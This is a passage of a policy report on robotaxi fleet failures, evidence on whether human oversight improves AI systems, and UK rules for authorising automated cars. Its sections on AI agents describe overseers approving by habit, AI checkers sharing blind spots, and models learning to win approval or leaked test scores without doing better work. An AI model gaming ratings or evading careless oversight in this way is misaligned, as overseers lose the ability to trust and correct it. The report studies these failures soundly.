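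Cars can also fail together because they depend on the same people or networks. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 p.m., requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars stood still at intersections. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counts 829 cars in the affected area and says over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of those stops were ordinary traffic delays.

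Waymos caused obstructions that would not appear in a crash rate. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. (SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops, not cars.) Robotaxis also blocked one another, which Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, sees as a reason to manage them as one system rather than as independent cars.

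On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, and could not move. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). An attacker could also exploit a weakness that many vehicles share. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles with the same flaw.

### Two fleets with the same average

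Suppose two hypothetical fleets each drive a million miles a day and average one injury crash a day. In the independent fleet, the crashes are unrelated. The linked fleet has fewer crashes on ordinary days, but once every ten years, on average, a shared fault causes 365 in a single day.

| | Independent fleet | Linked fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average on an ordinary day | 1 | 0.9 |
| Crashes from a shared fault | None | 365, on one day in 3,650 |
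| Long-run average per day | 1 | 0.9 + 365/3,650 = 1 |
| Day as bad as this about once in ten years | 6 or 7 crashes | More than 365 crashes |

Suppose an analyst collects five years of data on the linked fleet and calculates the usual 95% confidence interval, which assumes independent crashes. There is a 61% chance that the shared fault has not struck in that time, in which case the interval will run from about 0.86 to 0.94 crashes a day and the fleet will look significantly safer than the independent one. If the fault has struck once, the interval will run from about 1.05 to 1.15, and the fleet will look significantly more dangerous. Both intervals miss the true average of 1. Over many such five-year records, less than 1% of these "95%" intervals would contain the true average.

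A larger fleet doesn't solve this, because the analyst would still have only five years of observations in which the shared fault could appear. By the rule of three, the analyst would need 30 years without such a day to show that one happens less than once every ten years. The analyst could widen the interval to allow for linked crashes, but would have to guess how often they happen and how bad they are.

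The same limit applies to Waymo's reduction of between 85% and 99% in serious-injury crashes, because the interval reflects only the kinds of failure that have happened so far. The hypothetical fault, with 365 injury crashes in a million miles, is an extreme assumption, and no real robotaxi fault has injured people on anything like that scale. But the more cars share a fault, the more crashes it can cause in one day. Americans drive nearly 9 billion miles a day. If all of them rode in cars with the hypothetical fault, the bad day would bring about 3.2 million injury crashes, more than any hospital system could handle, even if the average for the decade were good.

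### Correcting the whole fleet at once

Shared software also has an advantage because a company can correct every car it runs, while human drivers each have to learn separately. Waymo began installing its school-bus fix on 5 November 2025 and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident, which is faster than any driver-education campaign could work.

Later incidents count against the stronger claim that one update corrects the fault permanently. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after the update, and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at the start and end of the day. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March 2026. In November 2026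 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The software fix may have substantially reduced the weekly rate of Waymo school bus incidents, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while some 35 school weeks passed between the fix and NHTSA's query. If incidents continued throughout, the fix could have cut their weekly rate by up to about 70% and most would still have come afterwards. But Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If the incidents stopped then too, the later ones all happened within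 about 15 school weeks, and the fix cannot have cut the weekly rate by much more than 40% over that period. These limits are rough because the fleet was also changing, and outsiders can't estimate the effect much more precisely while NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the stop arms. The November update could not have prevented this, because the software had correctly stopped the car and a person had overruled it.

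Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. This incident is consistent with that claim but cannot confirm it, since investigators chose it because a Waymo was involved.

Waymo's freeway record is worse for the claim. The company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May 2026 (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It took its cars off freeways, changed the software and gradually resumed the service from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody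 was hurt in either incident. On 11 November the California DMV declared the company's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

An update reaches every car within days, but it corrects only the fault the engineers have found, and the same dangerous behaviour can have several causes. An update can also introduce a new fault, as the August release did. Developers usually guard against this by releasing software to a few cars first. That did not catch the fault here, because the first incident Waymo knows of came on 22 September, after the release had reached most of the fleet.

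### What remains when the cars must stop

So far, halting a fleet has caused little trouble for anyone but its owner, because human drivers are still available. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in every market after California's order. Less than two weeks later, it paused all rides in the Bay Area before a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

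If California had already forbidden human driving and most cars ran Waymo's software, the same order would have nearly emptied the state's freeways. Ambulances, food deliveries and commuters would have depended on cars the DMV thought too dangerous to run. Knowing this, the company would have less reason to fear such an order.

Recovering the cars also takes human drivers. After the San Francisco power cut, people had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times, or about once for every 13 cars in the area. At that rate, a city with 100,000 such cars would need more than 7,000 retrievals in an evening. Each of those cars would need controls and someone able to drive it, or else a tow truck.

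No country has banned human driving, so nobody has measured how quickly a whole population would lose the ability to drive. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. Those pilots were professionals who still flew every week, whereas fifteen years into a driving ban, most people in their twenties would never have driven on a public road. A government could not safely let them drive during an emergency.

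A government could keep some fallback, though it would cost money. It could license and regularly retrain a reserve of drivers, or require manual controls in a share of cars. It could also limit how many cars run any one company's software. If four companies had equal shares and their faults were independent, each fault would affect a quarter as many cars, but faults would happen four times as often. The average would not change, but hospitals and roads would cope much better. However, the faults would not be fully independent, because a power cut or a failed mobile network could stop all four fleets at once.

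### Cases as a trigger for suspension

Regulators already suspend fleets because of single cases, but the suspensions vary widely in scope. California stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 but only Waymo's freeway driving in 2026. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new permits for the whole industry, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). It later resumed issuing them in some cities. A rule written in advance would make such decisions more predictable and less dependent on which videos spread.

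A fleet should be suspended when there is evidence of a fault that its cars share and that could kill someone, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre would have met that test after one crash, and the August release would have met it after a few school bus incidents. Suspending a fleet after any serious crash would be a bad rule. At Waymo's present rate and mileage, its cars are in about two serious-injury crashes a year. A fleet five times as large and equally safe would have nearly one a month, and would spend much of its time suspended while more dangerous human drivers took its place.

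Regulators should respond more strictly when a problem recurs after a company has declared it fixed, because the company misjudged either the cause or the remedy. This was the DMV's reason for the freeway ban. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes the department's reference to "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Regulators should also suspend a fleet after a false or incomplete report, since they can no longer tell what else the fleet might do.

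The suspension should cover only situations where the mechanism operates. A fault near school buses justifies keeping cars away from school routes at certain hours, but not stopping them at midnight. California's order follows this principle, and Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

To lift a suspension, the regulator needs evidence about the situation that went wrong, and total mileage does not provide it. If the regulator wants to know that cars pass a stopped school bus less than once in 1,000 encounters, it needs 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation, by the rule of three. A company could collect these encounters with safety drivers on board, counting every takeover as a failure. It would have to restart the count if it changed the relevant software.

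If the law required self-driving cars, the same trigger that suspends faulty cars would also have to suspend the ban on human driving, so the law would have to keep a reserve of drivers and cars with manual controls.

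## Experiments outside driving, and the claim that AI outperforms human oversight

Car companies have not published a trial showing what a human supervisor adds to an automated car. In medicine, the courts and the laboratory, researchers have run many experiments in which people work with AI systems, and some of these measure what the person adds. Their results bear on the much wider claim, which the driving record might seem to support, that AI systems in general do better without human oversight.

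A complete experiment measures how well the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI perform the same task. Each comparison between two of these results helps answer a different question.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| AI alone and person alone | Which of them does the task better? |
| Person with AI and person alone | Does the person do better with the AI? |
| Person with AI and AI alone | Does the AI do better with the person? |

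Waymo's crash record is evidence on the first question, for city driving. A government needs an answer to the last question to justify removing a human supervisor.

### What a person adds to an AI system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

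People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination fell short by 0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose among set options. It was ahead by 0.19 in tasks where participants wrote or designed something, but that could be chance, since there were only 34 such results.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better, but where the person was better, the two together beat either alone by 0.46. One team found both patterns when it gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people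 alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI.

Some arithmetic shows why a person's help becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and the person corrects a fraction *c* of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction *f* of its right ones. The person reduces the number of errors only if

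e × c > (1 − e) × f

A person who catches half the errors of an AI that is wrong 20% of the time can spoil up to 12.5% of its correct answers without lowering overall accuracy. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the same person can spoil only 0.5% of them. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If each error caught in the second case would have done a hundred times as much harm as each correct answer spoiled, the person could spoil half of the AI's correct answers before doing more harm than good. Removing a person can therefore improve average accuracy even when their main value is in preventing rare disasters.

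Later work has qualified the 2024 result without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the analysis and finds that most gave participants no feedback on whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was likely to be wrong. Humans and AI together tended to outperform either alone when participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, but tended to do worse when participants got explanations without feedback.

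The largest analysis so far is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers experiments with generative AI. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. These combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task.

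Only 171 of those 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so we still can't tell from most of this research whether the person is needed. The analysis also excluded papers that had not passed peer review. Because peer review takes time, many of the models it covers are probably well behind those now in use.

A more basic limit is that the experiments in the 2024 analysis give little evidence of how well people oversee AI. In over 95% of the systems, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, whereas an overseer normally lets most of the AI's work pass and rarely intervenes.

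### Breast screening with fewer human readings

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

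| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

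Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that were diagnosed before the next round, or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because a programme can find more cancers without preventing any harm. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if it could not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

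Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. The expert panel regards finding them as a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Still, some might never have harmed the women who had them.

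MASAI removed the second reader for most mammograms, but a radiologist still looked at every one. HealthDay quotes Jessie Gommers, the lead researcher, as saying that the method still needs a radiologist to do the reading. The trial compared two human readers with either one or two readers who had AI help, and it had no group in which the AI read alone. The AI's help may have more than made up for the missing reader.

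Other studies come closer to testing AI as a replacement for people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI with the first human reader on about 116,000 screening examinations. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the human, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5%. Using the AI alone in place of that reader would mean about two more cancers detected and ten more recalls per 1,000 women.

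A Spanish team assessed the mammograms of 31,301 women in two ways in parallel (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI cleared two thirds of the examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that cancer detection rose by more than 15%, and recalls by around 14% with the AI as first reader.

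This is good evidence for removing the human from a defined group of cases, but not from the remaining third, where the workflow kept two radiologists. In the trial, radiologists also read every mammogram in the usual way, including the easy cases, so they could catch a cancer that the AI had cleared. A programme that adopted the workflow would lose that protection.

### Judges with and without a risk score

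Kosuke Imai, a statistician at Harvard, and colleagues have run randomised trials of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal record to estimate how likely they are to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. A local rule turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person or require cash bail.

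*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers decided at random whether the judge would see an algorithm's risk score and bail recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24% when they had. Seeing it made no measurable difference to how often the judge was wrong. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have demanded bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. The language model Llama 3 had the same fault, but it is an old model, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

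A second trial, in Utah, found the opposite difference in severity. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges who did not see the score required cash bail against its recommendation in 53% of all cases, compared with 46% for judges who saw it. The score is the same everywhere, but the local rules, judges and procedures differ. Utah's judges, for example, worked from files, with no hearing.

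Which system is better also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. In Utah, the judge with the score looks better than the judge alone if bail is considered a serious harm, because judges who saw the score demanded it less often. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly better than the score alone when an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a release that led to a missed court date. When the outcome was violent crime instead, a weight of 0.35 was enough. They found no weight at which the score alone was clearly better. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about which system is better. This problem hardly arises in driving, where both systems are meant to avoid the same crashes.

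Averages also hide differences between judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes research in which some judges predicted misconduct better than the algorithm. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though having one predicted little. Making the algorithm's recommendation binding would restrain the weaker judges but also overrule the better ones, much as a ban on human driving would stop the safest drivers.

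### Mistakes that nobody can count

Researchers who compare judges with algorithms face a gap in the data called the selective labels problem. To tell whether a judge was wrong to demand bail, they must know what the defendant would have done if released without it, but they can observe this only for defendants the judge released.

The judge did not see the score in 943 of the Wisconsin cases. In 659 of these, the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation, so any mistakes count equally against both, and the comparison depends on the other 284. The judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended bail, and demanded bail from 89 for whom it recommended release. Suppose that 60 of the 195 then committed a crime (the 60 is invented, but the case counts are real). The table counts each release followed by a crime, and each unnecessary demand for bail, as one mistake.

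| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Cases | Would offend if released | Judge's mistakes | Score's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Bail | 195 | 60 | 60 | 135 |
| Bail | Release | 89 | None | 89 | 0 |
| Bail | Release | The same 89 | All | 0 | 89 |

If none of the 89 would have offended, the judge made 149 mistakes and the score made 135. If all of them would have, the judge made 60 and the score made 224. The score could therefore be slightly better than the judge or far worse, and data on the 705 people whom the judge released cannot settle which. An analyst who looked only at those 705 would count 60 mistakes by the judge and 135 by the score, and would miss every person who would not have offended but from whom the judge demanded bail.

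Random assignment narrows the range. Because the judge saw the score in randomly chosen cases, the cases with and without it should contain about the same share of people who would offend. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore estimate how much seeing the score changed the judge's error rate. They could still give only a range for the score acting alone. In Utah, Imai and colleagues obtained every document that the judges had read and compared people who had similar files but received different decisions. This comparison works if nothing outside the files influenced the judge.

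The Spanish screening trial largely avoided the problem because radiologists read even the mammograms that the AI had cleared. People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running software, usually have no such check. When a supervisor blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have done harm, so a count of blocked actions, like a count of takeovers in a supervised car, does not show how many disasters the supervisor prevented.

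### Overseeing is more than checking answers

Overseeing a system is a different job from the one the system does. When California DMV officials stopped Waymo's freeway service, they needed evidence of a fault and the power to act on it, but they didn't need to be able to drive better than a Waymo.

Catching wrong answers is only part of the job, and it is the only part that an accuracy score measures, even roughly.

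| What the overseer does | What a test would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Catches wrong outputs | Errors caught, and correct outputs spoiled |
| Notices that the system has the wrong goal | Harm from outputs that were correct by the system's own standard |
| Halts the system | Time from the first warning to the stop, and the harm done meanwhile |
| Answers for the result | Whether a named person had the authority and information to decide otherwise |
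| Hears appeals | How many people got a hearing, and how often it changed a wrong decision |

Risk scores used in bail decisions can have the wrong goal. They estimate what people will do if released, but Imai and colleagues point out that this does not show whether bail would change their behaviour. Some people would commit a crime with or without bail, and bail might make others more likely to commit one. A score could predict perfectly who will offend and still recommend bail for people whose behaviour it would not improve. Testing the score more thoroughly against its own target would never reveal this, so someone has to ask whether the target is the right one.

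People also value human control for reasons other than accuracy. *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* reports women's views on different ways of using AI. Some preferred that AI replace one of the two radiologists, because at least one person would still see every mammogram. Others were content to let AI alone read very low-risk mammograms if this gave human experts more time for difficult ones. A few would accept an AI that decided independently only if it were 100% accurate, a standard that no radiologist meets.

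Keeping a person involved does not guarantee any of these functions. Utah's judges had full authority over bail, but they decided without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. A nominal human reviewer can even weaken an appeal. Wilson, Swana and colleagues note in *Humanwashing* (2026) that some European rights to an explanation apply only when a decision is fully automated. A company that adds a clerk to approve its algorithm's decisions may therefore remove the right to an explanation without giving the affected person a real hearing.

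### Inattention and approval by habit

The first argument against keeping human control is that people do the job badly. In Sweden, two radiologists reading each mammogram without AI support still missed about a quarter of the cancers found by the end of the follow-up. Overseeing a machine that is usually right can be even harder, because the overseer has little to do until something goes wrong.

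Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with experience of marking students' work to oversee an AI that did the marking. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most marked the answers again and compared their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt bored or useless. Those who found the job more rewarding looked for particular problems, such as students the AI had wrongly failed. The study explains why oversight can go badly but not how often it does, because the researchers did not measure how many errors anyone caught.

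Faas and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work, and these help to locate the failure. Overseers must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. A clerk with an "approve" button, a long queue and no access to the evidence fails at least the second condition. Removing that clerk may do little harm, but it does not follow that a specialist with time, information and a stop button would be equally useless.

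The same problem is worse for people who supervise AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step and gradually stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, overseers may also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes.

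A hypothetical case shows how the habit forms. Suppose an agent asks its user for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes a day, and the user would see a harmful one about once a week. Approving everything unread would save those 100 minutes and be right 99.9% of the time, but it would let every harmful action through.

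Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, and some of the evidence they cite is self-reported. They propose redesigning oversight, with pauses at important decisions, staff rotation, and regular practice doing the task by hand. Their evidence fits this proposal as well as it fits removing people. To choose between the two, researchers would have to compare the agent alone with the agent under redesigned oversight, and include the rare harmful cases.

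Wilson and colleagues relay a stronger objection from the public policy researcher Ben Green, that requiring human oversight can do harm because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame the overseer. If the agency would have rejected the algorithm without that reassurance, oversight has made things worse, even if the overseer catches some errors. This is a good argument against accepting a human's presence as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to trust the same algorithm alone.

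### AI systems as checkers

A company could replace the human overseer with another AI system, which would not get bored but could fail in other ways. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in human teams: agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, but having the agents criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

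The 2026 meta-analysis is itself an example of AI work under AI supervision. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, then had a second agent, built on a different family of models, review a larger random sample. The two agents mostly agreed, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that agreement does not establish accuracy, because models from different families can make similar errors.

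How much a second checker helps depends on how far its mistakes overlap with the first one's. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 1% will get past both. If the second also misses half of what the first misses, 5% will. Butler and Finelli made the same point about aircraft software in 1993. A human and an AI may well share fewer blind spots than two AI systems do, which would be a reason to keep a human checker even if that person is worse at the task on average. But the overlap has to be measured for each task, and people who approve by habit add almost no independent check.

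### Five conditions behind the driving comparison

Driverless cars are a good test case because driving meets several conditions that make a comparison with people possible. Lin and colleagues use automated driving as their example, but argue that the same gaps between data and claims can appear wherever people use AI. The table covers five conditions for driverless cars, AI that reads mammograms, and AI agents that do software or office work.

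| Condition | Driverless cars | AI reading mammograms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are visible | Yes, for crashes | Mostly, after about two years | For some tasks |
| Exposure has a natural measure | Yes, miles | Yes, women screened | No general one |
| The human benchmark is known | Yes, after corrections | Yes | Rarely |
| Conditions are stable | Within one area, until the software changes | Until the software changes | Seldom |
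| The system does not adapt to the measurement | Largely | Largely | Often fails |

A serious crash leaves damage, injured people and usually a police report. Some of an agent's failures are equally obvious, as when a program will not run, but others can stay hidden for months. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently delete files or expose private data. Human interventions are easy to log, but counts of them are hard to interpret. Companies testing automated cars in California used to report to the state how often the automation disengaged. Lin and colleagues explain that these counts could not be used to rank the companies, which tested on different routes and in different ways. Intervention counts are even harder to interpret for agents, because fewer interventions may mean that the agent has improved or that its users have stopped checking its work.

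Miles are an imperfect measure of exposure, but they are hard to dispute. An agent's exposure could be measured in tasks, actions or hours of work, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks in 200 actions each and causes 3 harmful errors, while a person does the same tasks in 20 actions each and causes 1. The agent has three times the person's error rate per task but 70% fewer errors per action. Tasks are the better unit here because the employer wants the tasks done, however many actions they take. Even so, a task involving a company's payroll offers far more opportunity for harm than one involving a single spreadsheet.

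Police forces have recorded crashes by human drivers for decades. Few employers keep comparable records of how often an accountant or programmer makes a serious mistake, so researchers usually have to create a benchmark by giving people the same tasks as the AI. Participants in an experiment may not work as they would in their own jobs, where they can ask colleagues for help and have a reputation to protect. Medicine and the courts are exceptions. Screening programmes track missed cancers, and courts record missed court dates and new arrests, though the court data can't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

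Even a narrow system can change after it has been evaluated. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of one such model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. In a programme like MASAI's, where women with the highest score get a second reader, that update would change which women get one. Developers design agents to work in many settings without detailed instructions, so nobody can list in advance all the situations they will meet. A user can also give an agent a new tool or wider access in an afternoon. Waymo's record applies to the cities where its cars have driven, and an agent's record on one company's code is at least as limited a guide to its work in another company's accounts.

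The last condition may be the hardest for agents to meet. If a car company adjusts its software to reduce serious crashes and succeeds, people are safer, because the measurement is very close to the goal. But developers often train language models on human ratings, and a model can get better ratings without doing better work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. They also warn that careless approvals could feed back into training, so that the next model learns to produce whatever tired people approve. Test questions can also leak into training data, which raises a model's score but not its ability.

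The comparison with driving is therefore closest for an agent that does one repeated job with checkable results. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers' invoices and wants to show that the agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 payments. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 payments in a row without a serious mistake. At 1,000 payments a day, that would take a month, if auditors checked every payment and the software stayed the same. To learn whether a human reviewer still helps, the company could randomly assign invoices to the agent alone or to the agent with a reviewer. If the reviewer made no useful difference, the company could reasonably stop requiring human approval for each payment. It would still need someone to handle complaints from unpaid suppliers and someone able to switch the agent off.

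## Tests regulators have used before removing or requiring a human

Governments have rarely run a trial like the invoice trial before deciding whether a person must stay involved. They have used other tests, with different human standards, kinds of proof and checks afterwards. The table lists some of these decisions in transport and medicine.

| Decision | Effect on people's control | Status |
|---|---|---|
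| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Permits cars to drive with nobody watching the road | Passed in 2024, but no car can be authorised before 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Permits automated cars that meet a common standard | Due to take effect in early 2027 |
| California's AB 316 and AB 2286 | Would have required a person in heavy automated trucks | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |
| Colorado's HB 26-1286 | Would require a person in heavy automated trucks | Introduced in 2026 |
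| European study of smaller airline crews | Explored permission to leave one pilot at the controls while cruising | No permission; the study did not find enough evidence |
| US clearance of an eye-screening AI | Permits clinics to screen without a clinician reading the images | Granted in 2018 |
| Utah's prescription trial | Permits an AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor checking each one | Began in January 2026 |
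| US rule on electronic stability control | Requires automation in new cars but leaves the driver in charge | Issued in 2007, fully in force since 2011 |

Only the stability-control rule forces automation on people who may not want it, and they still drive the car.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. Each authorisation names the places and circumstances in which the car meets this test, so a car could qualify for city streets but not for motorways. Before the secretary can authorise any car, the government must write a statement of safety principles and get both Houses of Parliament to approve it.

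The Act gives that statement two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with these cars than without them. The second aim is broader than a crash rate per mile because it also covers the extra travel that Zipper fears.

The UK government published its draft principles in June 2026. Its *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a careful and competent driver sets a higher standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. If Noah Goodall's American estimate holds in Britain, a car would have to crash about a third less often than average to match a careful and competent driver. Some respondents wanted an even higher standard, but the government declined, partly because nobody had defined one and partly because extra requirements would delay cars that could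 save lives.

It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because British trials are too small to test one, local collision records are unreliable in places, and collision figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. About 1,600 people die each year on British roads over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or one death per 200 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it does better. In October 2026 only a couple of dozen test vehicles were driving around London, all with safety drivers, according to *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026). If 24 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would take 500 years to cover 600 million miles.

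The draft therefore judges a car by how it drives, using ten principles that include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and dealing safely with emergency services. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping. That method would compare the system with a human who drives well enough to start training as an examiner.

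The government expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to have fewer crashes. That is plausible, but a driving test covers only the situations the examiner thinks of. In September 2025, Waymo's software was sending cars past stopped school buses, yet they would probably have passed any test that did not include a school bus.

Under the draft, if a company compares its cars with people, it should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's main comparison would meet neither condition because it uses average drivers in American cities. The government still cites Waymo's results as a sign that automated cars can do better than the average driver, but notes that the results come from one operator.

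After authorisation, a named company is responsible for keeping the car up to standard. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a car breaks a traffic law even once, and can suspend it on suspicion while investigating. The government must also report on the cars' performance every year. Crash statistics could therefore lead to a car losing its authorisation, even though they play little part in granting the first authorisations.

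BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. Local authorities will have a say over taxi-like services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for giving consent that include congestion, accessibility and passengers' personal safety as well as road danger.

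### The UN standard

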